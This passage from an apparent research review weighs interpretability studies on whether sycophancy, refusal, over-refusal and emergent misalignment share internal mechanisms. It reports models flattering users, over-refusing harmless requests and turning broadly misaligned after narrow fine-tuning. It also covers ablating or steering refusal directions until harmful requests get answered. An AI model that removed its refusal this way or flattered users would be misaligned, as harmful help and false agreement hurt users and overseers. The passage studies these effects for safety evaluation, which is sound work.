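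The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's, so these patterns accounted for most of the change. Attention to the hint's text fell in one of the models, so the change wasn't simply due to more attention to the hint. The heads in this study follow a user's suggestion, whereas those Pandey found seem to detect that it is wrong, and the hint-following heads play only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions. But in both studies the heads remain after large changes in behaviour.

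If nearly all models have heads that register false claims, and developers mostly change how much weight a model gives a user's opinion, sycophancy scores will vary widely between models for reasons unrelated to those heads. The correlation between sycophancy and honesty scores across models could then be low even though both benchmarks depend partly on the same heads within each model.

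## Are sycophancy and refusal each one thing inside a model?

If a label such as "sycophancy" or "refusal" names a single cause inside a model, benchmarks that share the label should depend on the same mechanism. A model can be sycophantic by accepting a user's false claim, flattering the user or adopting the user's opinions. It can refuse a request that is harmful or one that only sounds harmful. A single sycophancy or refusal score combines these cases.

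### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, while in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. To make sure the praise was undeserved, the researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor and had the model call the professor brilliant for a simple subtraction.

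They used nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They kept only questions whose answers the model clearly knew. It had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. This rules out uncertainty as the reason the model agrees.

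For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of responses that showed it, subtracted the average for responses that didn't, and found the main direction common to all nine datasets. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about .99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (.07). They partly realigned in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine below .2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

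The angle between the praise and agreement directions is weak evidence about whether one tendency leads the model to both flatter and agree. The researchers added praise to the responses and varied it independently of agreement, so agreement cancels out of the praise direction. Any model that distinguishes flattery from agreement in a text would therefore produce a cosine near zero.

The angle between the two kinds of agreement has a simpler explanation than two mechanisms for agreeing. Suppose a model represents only two things, on perpendicular axes: whether the answer agrees with the user, with strength *A*, and whether the user's claim is true, with strength *T*. If agreement and disagreement with true and false claims are all equally common, subtracting the average of the other cases gives a direction proportional to (*A*, −*T*) for sycophantic agreement and (*A*, *T*) for genuine agreement.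 The cosine is then

cos = (*A*² − *T*²) / (*A*² + *T*²)

This is .99 when *T* is 7% of *A*, and .07 when *T* is 93% of *A*. A single agreement signal, joined by a truth signal in the middle layers, would therefore produce nearly the same angles. It would also fit the evidence that a sycophancy score depends on both the user's influence and how strongly the model represents the claim as wrong.

### Can each behaviour change alone?

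Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three of the models along each direction and counted how often each behaviour occurred, because the angle between two directions doesn't show whether a model uses them independently. The table gives the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, averaged across layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
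|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 30B** | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| **Qwen3 4B** | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The experiment's design nearly guarantees that the two kinds of agreement will look separate, even if a single mechanism controls both. The models knew the answers, so before steering they accepted almost every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Strengthening a shared mechanism would make the model accept more false claims, but its acceptance of true claims could barely rise. Weakening it would make the model accept fewer true claims, but its acceptance of false claims could barely fall.

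A harder test avoids most of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 30B accepted a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and a true one in 6.2%, so both rates had room to fall. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered acceptance of false claims by 4.5 points and of true claims by 0.2, while subtracting the genuine direction lowered them by 0.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. A single mechanism controlling both kinds of agreement wouldn't produce this pattern. The effects are small, though, as 0.9 points is about 22 of the 2,451 answers.

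The Qwen models give a fairer test of whether praise is separate from sycophantic agreement, because agreement started near zero and had room to rise. Steering towards praise hardly raised it. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards praise changed one of the agreement behaviours by an average of 7.9 points, more than the 7.1 points by which steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement itself. The 7.9 points are only a fifth of the effect on praise, but it is hard to call the behaviours independent in this model. The researchers also measured praise in a different format, by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are".

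Steering two behaviors independently doesn't rule out a common cause earlier in the network. A tendency to please could form in the early layers and then feed separate signals for agreement and praise. In Qwen3 30B, steering only began to have selective effects around layer 20, so the layers before it could contain such a shared tendency. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results support their rejection of a fully unified account of sycophancy, but don't rule out a partly unified one.

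Results from longer conversations are mixed. In SYCON-Bench, the user presses a false belief over several turns. Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering it towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10). Neither changed how much it praised the user.

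Sycophancy looks more unified in people's ratings of chatbot behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds three factors in these ratings (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that reflect one overall construct. This doesn't contradict the steering results. The study compared a chatbot prompted to be highly sycophantic with a less sycophantic one, and such a prompt could raise all three factors through separate mechanisms.

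*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that open praise and subtler kinds of affirmation express a single tendency to flatter. It also finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contributions. Vennemeyer and colleagues mainly tested praise of the user or the question, so their praise direction may not cover the most common kind of excessive praise.

If a benchmark combines false agreement and flattery in one score, a developer could improve that score by training away the flattery without reducing the false agreement. The steering results make this plausible enough that evaluators should report the two separately, even if they also publish a total.

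### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion types. In the factual conversations, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user replies with something like "No, that's false." In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant takes a more neutral position, and the user objects in the same way. The model counts as sycophantic if it then abandons its first position. Both types draw the user's objections from the same list of ten, which removes one difference in format between them.

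Baez and colleagues took their standard of evidence, the *double dissociation*, from the study of cognitive disorders, where it means that each of two abilities can fail while the other remains intact. They trained a probe and a steering direction on each kind of sycophancy, then tried both on the other kind.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual probe: AUC on facts, on opinions** | .98, .91 | .91, .61 |
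| **Opinion probe: AUC on opinions, on facts** | .93, .87 | .92, .70 |
| **Change in factual sycophancy: factual direction, opinion direction** | 68, 64 points | 22, 11 points |
| **Change in opinion sycophancy: opinion direction, factual direction** | 80, 82 points | 59, 19 points |
| **Cosine between the directions** | .84 | −.11 |

In Gemma, the opinion and factual directions each work about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, each works much better on its own kind, but this is not a double dissociation because the opinion direction still changes factual sycophancy half as much as the factual direction does. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so their angle alone would have suggested almost no connection.

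The similarity in Gemma may partly reflect its style. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses detected sycophancy with an AUC of .97 for facts and .91 for opinions, almost as well as the probes did. Gemma gave in with phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" for a fact about the Nile and "You're right to push back" for an opinion about museums. A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy could detect the other by picking up on such phrases, and steering towards them could also make a response count as sycophantic. The word classifier did less well in Llama (.88 and .84). Testing this classifier on the kind of sycophancy it wasn't trained on would show how much of the difference between the models comes from wording.

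These results differ from those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found a similar structure in every model they examined. Both could be right, because the studies compared different things. Praise may be separate from agreement in most models, while agreement on facts and agreement on opinions may share a mechanism only in some. Pandey, who found nearly perpendicular directions for facts and opinions, also used different models and prompts.

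A shared mechanism doesn't make two scores interchangeable. Before Baez and colleagues balanced their data, Gemma gave in on 74.0% of factual conversations and 25.9% of opinion conversations, excluding unclear responses. Llama gave in on 33.6% and 44.0%, respectively. Gemma was therefore more sycophantic than Llama on facts but less so on opinions, and their ranking on a combined score would depend on the mix of questions. The gap between facts and opinions was larger in Gemma, the model with the more similar directions. Facts and opinions may trigger the same mechanism to different degrees.

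The internal result, unlike the scores, can help a developer predict whether a change that reduces one kind of sycophancy will also reduce the other. It is likely to in Gemma but may not in Llama. Steering Llama with one combined direction lowered opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while adjusting two separate directions lowered it to 7%. The difference was smaller for factual sycophancy, at 11% versus 9%. Using two directions would probably have done somewhat better in any case, because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from.

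### Recognising harm and refusing

The best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found one direction that strongly controls whether a model refuses. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it mostly stopped them from refusing harmful ones. A single refusal score therefore seems reasonable, although a direction that controls whether a model refuses may not represent the reason for the refusal.

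Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for that reason by examining the model's mistakes. When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harmfulness and refusal always occur together. Only one of them is present when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about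 0.1.

Since the two directions come from different tokens, position alone could explain some of the angle between them. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested what each direction does. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

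The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just a push towards refusing, because a push towards refusing should favour "No". The other half of the test is weaker, because if the refusal direction makes words such as "No" more likely, the answer will stay at "No" even if the model's assessment of harm changes. A reader of the researchers' post about the study raised the related objection that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words that express refusal.

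*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the direction for harm with the change that accompanies refusal at each layer of a multilingual model, so the result doesn't depend on a difference in layers. The cosines between the two are no larger than .10 in absolute value. The model detects harm similarly across languages but refuses more reliably in some than in others. It could therefore have a low refusal score in one language even though it detects the harm.

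A small cosine can still come from the choice of prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws its claim that harm and refusal are separate features, because refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had exaggerated the difference. Prompt format can also distort these measurements. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, prompts with images lie far along the refusal direction whether they are safe or unsafe. Correcting for the average effect of images restores much of the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts. Without that correction, a researcher comparing a text benchmark with an image benchmark could mistake the effect of the images for a difference in refusal.

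The test with "Certainly" and "No" makes it likely that harm recognition and refusal are at least partly separate in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied. Two models could then have the same refusal score for different reasons, one because it fails to recognise harm and the other because it recognises harm but answers anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that these failures need opposite remedies, with more or better safety data for the first and repair of the link between recognition and refusal for the second. The paper also reports a failed attempt to tell the two failures apart with a probe. Training may be able to reduce the separation, since *HARC* (2026) describes a method that ties the harm-recognition and refusal directions together to make models safer.

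### Refusal and over-refusal

The negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores could come from one mechanism or two. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a mixture, in which refusal and over-refusal share their last step but not the recognition of harm. When a model refuses a harmless request, its internal state at the end of the instruction resembles its state for other harmless requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembles its state for other refused requests.

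Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue for a sharper separation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about a dangerous chemical. They calculated one direction from harmless prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused, and another from the same answered prompts to harmless prompts it refused. The cosine between the two directions was .41 at layer 17, which the researchers call partial overlap.

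The cosine of .41 may not reflect any overlap, because both directions start from the same average. If the three averages were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine of .5 even if the averages had nothing in common. The cosine of .41 is slightly below that baseline.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found an even lower cosine, about .10, between the same kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B. When they recalculated each direction from different samples, the cosine between versions was .92 for harmful refusals and .77 for over-refusals, so noise doesn't explain the low value. Applying the correction psychologists use for unreliable tests gives .10 / √(.92 × .77) = .12.

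The content of the prompts could explain it, however. The direction for harmful refusals combines a difference in harm, *h*, with a difference in refusal, *r*. If over-refusal involved exactly the same refusal signal without the harm, the cosine would be

cos = *r* / √(*h*² + *r*²)

This equals .10 when *h* is about ten times *r*. So two identical refusal signals could look almost unrelated because harm dominates one of the directions.

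A fairer contrast compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses this contrast to reduce the influence of harmful content. In Joad and colleagues' data, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of .28 with the over-refusal direction. Harmful content therefore explains part of the low overlap, but probably not all of it. The refused and answered prompts may still differ in how obvious the harm is.

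Over-refusal looks less like one thing when the data come from different sources. Joad and colleagues calculated an over-refusal direction from XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Its cosine similarity was about .15 with the over-refusal direction from their main data and about .53 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the over-refusal label fails on both convergent and discriminant validity here. The XSTest direction is based on only 23 refused prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

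In the same study's main comparison of 11 types of refusal, a different direction has the potentially misleading label "over-refusal". It contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with the safe ones, so it should mostly represent appropriate refusal. Its cosine of .63 with a general safety direction is therefore not evidence that over-refusal and refusal are alike.

### Do interventions separate them?

Maskey and colleagues' interventions suggest that harmful refusal and over-refusal share more than the angles between their directions indicate. Weakening the direction for harmful refusals cut the refusal rate from 65% to 20% on harmful prompts and from 55% to 25% on harmless ones. The researchers emphasise that the first drop was larger, but the second still removed more than half of the over-refusals, so the direction matters for both behaviours. A method tailored to each task eliminated over-refusal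 but also reduced harmful refusals from 65% to 30%. Neither intervention changed one behaviour while leaving the other intact, so there was no double dissociation.

The samples are also small. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, so they are little evidence that over-refusal varies by task. A search for the attention heads responsible for refusals was inconclusive. The most influential heads reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals and none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. If they reversed both kinds at the same rate, there would be about a 53% chance of seeing no reversals in ten.

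Joad and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, towards refusal. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of requests that were impossible, incomplete or better suited to a professional. In three models, adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, except that the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed either rate in Qwen 7B. The researchers compare this effect to turning a single control knob. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction was added, so the directions could differ only slightly. At a moderate strength, the direction for professional advice made it refuse 82% of harmless prompts and the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 38%, though both made it refuse more than 90% of harmful ones.

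The directions also changed the reasons the models gave. Steering Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as human made it cite what an AI can't do in all 25 test refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the most common reason was safety, at 48%. With a safety direction removed, models still declined between 11% and 49% of requests that were impossible, were incomplete or treated the model as human, so these refusals must depend partly on something else. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a safety success could credit a model for declining a task it can't do, such as drawing a picture.

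Joad and colleagues explain the mixture of similarity and difference with a core of shared features. Using sparse autoencoders, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts for each type of refusal. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But many of the 16,384 features may never be active at the one token the researchers examined. Those features would tie at zero, and Sheng and Fu found that ties can inflate overlap. The researchers also used the same harmless prompts for most types of refusal, so features peculiar to those prompts could appear on many of the lists. Comparing two unrelated sets of harmless prompts in the same way would provide a baseline.

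Other work suggests that "one direction" and "separate directions" are both inadequate descriptions. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. They concluded that researchers must consider nonlinear effects to identify truly distinct mechanisms, because changing one direction can alter what a perpendicular one does later in the network. Some over-refusals may also be closer to ordinary refusals than others. *EmoRSS* (2026) treats over-refusals caused by emotional language as a reversible shift within the same subspace that represents refusal.

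The mismatch between XSTest and the other over-refusal data matters most when evaluators want to fix over-refusal. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that one over-refusal benchmark may be enough to rank models. But a developer who reduces refusals on that benchmark can't assume that the model will also refuse fewer harmless requests of other kinds. The developer needs to test those separately, along with harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

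## Does changing one safety behaviour inside a model change the others?

If two benchmarks depend on the same mechanism, altering that mechanism should change both scores more than a random change of the same size would. This is a stricter test than counting shared heads. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, silencing the heads used for both sycophancy and judging statements nearly tripled sycophancy but left accuracy on the statements almost unchanged.

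Researchers need to compare an intervention with a random change on each score separately, because the intervention can be far better than the random change at reducing sycophancy but no better at increasing refusal.

### Less sycophancy, about the same refusal

If a single tendency to please causes many safety failures, a less sycophantic model should refuse more harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this prediction in three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

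The researchers began with prompts from seven areas in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgement: bad plans, emotional grievances, false premises, faulty reasoning, questionable conduct, biased judgements and harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt twice, once under instructions to be sycophantic and once under instructions to be independent. Using 1,400 such pairs, they picked the sparse autoencoder feature with the highest average activation in the sycophantic answers relative to the independent ones. Adding this feature while the 2B model was answering turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.

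In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, and added the feature to the model's activations throughout the training. They then removed the feature and tested what the model had learned. Because the feature supplies part of the sycophancy in the training answers, fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Let *a* be the amount of sycophancy that comes from the weights, *a*₀ its starting value, *T* the total that fits the training answers best, and β the amount that the researchers add. If *w* is the importance of fitting the answers and ρ is the resistance to changing the weights, training settles at

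*a* = (*w*(*T* − β) + ρ*a*₀) / (*w* + ρ)

With *w* = ρ = 1, *a*₀ = 0 and *T* = 10, ordinary fine-tuning gives *a* = 5. Adding β = 4 during training gives *a* = 3, and only this remains once the researchers remove the feature. A negative β should leave the model more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning.

Both predictions held at moderate strengths. In the largest model, 345 of 400 test answers were sycophantic after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 131 were when the researchers had added the feature at β = 5, a drop of 62.0%. In the same comparison, the number of refusals to 296 clearly harmful requests rose from 237 to 242, or 2.1%. A larger rise was possible, since the model had failed to refuse 59 of the requests after ordinary fine-tuning.

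In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points and refusal by 7.1. In the 9B model, sycophancy fell substantially and refusal fell slightly at a stronger dose. Negative doses made all three models more sycophantic, but refusal stayed the same in one, rose slightly in another and fell modestly in the third.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random features per model. They measured the gap in sycophancy rates between negative and positive doses of the same size, averaged over three small doses. For the chosen feature, the gap was 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B model and 41.0 in the 35B model. The largest gaps in the same direction from random features were 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 points. For refusal, however, random features could match or exceed the gains from the chosen one. So the chosen feature has a specific effect on sycophancy, but there is no good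 evidence that it has one on direct refusal.

Harmful requests were one of the seven areas used to find the feature. In that area the "sycophantic" answer complies and the "independent" one keeps to safety limits, so the researchers partly selected the feature for its link with compliance. The same area supplied 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. This overlap should have made sycophancy and refusal look more connected than they are, yet direct refusal hardly changed, which strengthens the case for separate mechanisms. The result also fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, because flattering less doesn't in itself make a model better at recognising harm.

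### Refusal under pressure

A plain harmful request contains little for a sycophantic model to respond to. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the 296 requests with a short addition that expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to answer directly. They used stronger doses of the feature for this test (10, 80 and 30 for the three models). The table gives the share of requests refused.

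| Model and type of request | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2B, plain** | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| **2B, pressured** | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| **9B, plain** | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| **9B, pressured** | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| **35B, plain** | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| **35B, pressured** | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

In the largest model, fine-tuning on sycophantic answers cut refusal under pressure by 27.7 points, and adding the feature prevented about 95% of the loss. Both fine-tuned versions refused the same 235 requests when asked plainly. Under pressure, the version without the added feature gave harmful help on 54 of these requests where the version with it did not, and the reverse never happened.

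It is much less clear that reducing sycophancy caused the recovery. The researchers report random-feature controls for plain requests but not for pressured ones, and at strong doses random features reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much as the chosen feature did. Any strong disturbance during training might keep a model from learning the training answers properly, which would leave it closer to where it started on every measure. This would not fully explain the 2B model's result, because that model ended up refusing more than it had before any fine-tuning. The chosen feature was also partly a compliance feature from the start, so a change in compliance isn't strong evidence about sycophancy.

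The 2B model is also an exception to the study's general conclusion that the benefit is clearer under pressure. Its refusals rose from 124 to 224 for plain requests and from 170 to 222 for pressured ones. At half the dose, refusals of plain requests fell. A single mechanism with a steady effect on refusal wouldn't produce this pattern.

The additions may not act as pressure. Before fine-tuning, all three models refused more often with them, by 23 points in the 2B model. Each addition is an instruction not to refuse or a complaint about refusals, and that alone may make a base model more likely to refuse. The result is still useful to evaluators because it suggests that a model's scores on plain and pressured requests can diverge.

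### Starting from refusal or truthfulness

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to reduce refusal, bias or hallucination and measured the side effects across nine areas of safety. Weakening refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Its effects on moral judgement and on agreement with toxic statements ranged from severe in Llama 3.1 8B to negligible in Qwen2.5 7B.

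Weakening refusal increased sycophancy in one study, while reducing sycophancy did little to improve plain refusal in another. These results are compatible, because declining a request and contradicting a user might both depend on a shared mechanism. Damaging that mechanism would then harm both behaviours, but training a model to flatter less wouldn't necessarily strengthen it. This explanation is speculative, since the two studies used different models, interventions and tests of sycophancy, and Siu and colleagues included no random control among the five steering methods they compared.

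Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that two established methods of making Llama 3 8B more truthful also made it more willing to help with such requests. They then found a direction for hallucination and steered the model away from it. The strongest steering raised accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 14.4% to 26.1%, but it also raised harmful compliance from below 1% to about 70%. With mild steering, accuracy rose by about one percentage point at most and harmful compliance stayed below 3%.

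They attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both behaviours. They call the overlap between hallucination heads and refusal heads notable but don't give a figure for it, or for the overlap between unrelated tasks. They identified both sets of heads with prompts that asked the model to choose between A and B, so some of the shared heads may only select a letter. To find the refusal heads, they used harmful prompts on which steering towards truthfulness had already stopped the model from refusing, so their choice of prompts partly built in the connection they were looking for. Altering 20 of the shared heads weakened refusal, but they report no comparison with altering 20 random heads, or with random steering of the same strength.

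The same study gives better-controlled evidence that the two behaviours can be separated. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with refusal but not with wrong answers. They protected these features from change while fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions mixed with some harmful examples. Harmful compliance on one benchmark was 4.0% when they protected the refusal features and 40.0% when they protected random ones. Accuracy on the commonsense questions was nearly the same (82.0% and 82.6%), and the model with protected refusal features did slightly better on TruthfulQA than the original. Heads involved in both behaviours can therefore carry separate signals, and a developer who targets those signals may avoid a trade-off that appears when targeting whole heads.

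Shared components with opposite effects on two behaviours are most likely to matter when a safety benchmark rewards withholding information and an honesty benchmark rewards giving it.

### Two failures of control

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* that refusal failure and sycophancy have related but distinct mechanisms. They sorted the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B by the texts that activate them into 270 groups, called parcels after the regions of a brain map. They gave each parcel a label, such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation", and then compared normal responses with faulty ones.

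Hallucination and social bias appeared mainly as problems in selecting and weighing information. Refusal failure and sycophancy were associated with larger differences in parcels concerned with controlling behaviour, so the researchers class both as failures of control. They say that in a refusal failure, the model doesn't hold back harmful content, and activity shifts from legal and moral evaluation towards planning and step-by-step guidance, while in sycophancy, social pressure from the user replaces independent evaluation.

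This is a reasonable way to combine the two labels, but the comparison can't show that it's correct. The researchers measured activations over the model's answers. Refusals often mention laws and ethics, and harmful answers often contain instructions, so the parcels could differ just because the texts do. Even a true shared class would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, just as activity in the same brain region is weak evidence that two experiences are the same.

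The interventions are more informative. Sun and colleagues raised the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6% by strengthening and weakening parcels. In their main results, they evaluate each repair on the failure it was meant to fix. If the refusal repair also reduced sycophancy and left the model willing to answer harmless questions, that would be good evidence that a common system controls these behaviours.

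### One cause behind many bad answers

The best evidence that one change can lower many safety scores comes from *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later researchers got the same broad effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

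In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed a common cause. They extracted a direction from a misaligned model by taking the average difference between its activations during misaligned and aligned answers. Models fine-tuned on different datasets had similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which removing the direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. It also notes that all the fine-tuned models started from the same released model, which may partly explain why their directions are similar.

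Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended the comparison from directions to attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on the medical, financial and sports data and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Two lists of five heads chosen at random would share 0.07 heads on average.

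They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical advice** | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| **Financial advice** | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
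| **Extreme sports** | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every version, the selected heads did better than all ten random sets, and the answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between versions also preserved most of their effect on which answers the model favoured, so the heads seem to function similarly in each. These are the right controls, but the test used only nine prompts. The medical version also wrote the 50 pairs of answers used to derive all three directions, which could make the versions look more alike than they are.

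The common cause seems to depend on the format of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated Soligo's comparison with more varied data. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of .77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −.04. In Qwen2.5 32B, they rewrote the medical data as code with the same content, and the directions from the two versions had a cosine of only .46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

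This resembles method variance, because the directions depended more on the data's format than on its content. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, so the heads they found may be common to misaligned advice but not to misalignment in general. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the phenomenon brittle, because minor properties of the training data strongly affected the outcome.

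### Personas

If a model can take on something like a character, changing that character would alter many behaviours at once. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for such characters using *persona vectors*. They computed each vector by comparing a model's activations under a prompt that asks for a trait, such as being evil, with its activations under a prompt that asks for the opposite. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these vectors, and this shift could explain emergent misalignment. They also extracted a vector for sycophancy and used it to monitor and change the trait. Wang and colleagues adapted their training method from this work.

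*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) adds evidence that sycophancy is connected to broader traits. Vectors for roles, extracted without reference to sycophancy, changed it about as well as vectors made to change it. The paper also cites a study in which a persona's agreeableness correlated with its sycophancy at up to .87.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that a misaligned model has switched to an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average correlation of −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Reporting only the best layer for each combination somewhat inflates this figure, but the pattern appeared across many layers. When they prompted a model to act as an evil persona, distance made no difference to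 how evil its answers were.

This rules out a switch that is either on or off for every prompt, but not a common cause that some prompts trigger more than others, which is roughly what *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests. That study found broad but uneven misalignment, with moderate to high overlap between the activation changes on training prompts and those on test prompts.

Correlations between benchmark scores across released models could easily miss a cause of this kind. Developers don't normally train assistants on dangerous medical advice, so these models may differ little in how strongly such a direction is active. But one bad training run could still lower scores on honesty, resistance to sycophancy and refusal together.

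### How broad and specific mechanisms can coexist

Evidence of a common cause and evidence of separate ones need not conflict. Suppose that two benchmark scores, *y*₁ and *y*₂, each depend on a broad tendency *G* and on a mechanism of their own:

*y*₁ = 0.6*G* + 0.8*S*₁

*y*₂ = 0.6*G* + 0.8*S*₂

A single intervention can't show how many mechanisms underlie the two scores. Raising only *S*₁ by one unit raises the first score by 0.8 and doesn't change the second, so the benchmarks seem to measure different things. Raising only *G* by one unit raises both scores by 0.6, so they seem to measure the same thing. Most real steering directions probably affect a mixture of these quantities. For example, raising *G* and *S*₁ by one unit each adds 1.4 to the first score and 0.6 to the second, a side effect 43% as large as the main effect. If the three quantities vary independently and equally across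 models, the scores correlate at .36 whichever intervention is used.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found a steering direction for each of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal strictness. They kept the directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour, about 50 in each of three models. They then steered the model along each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. The slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength measures how much steering one behaviour changes another.

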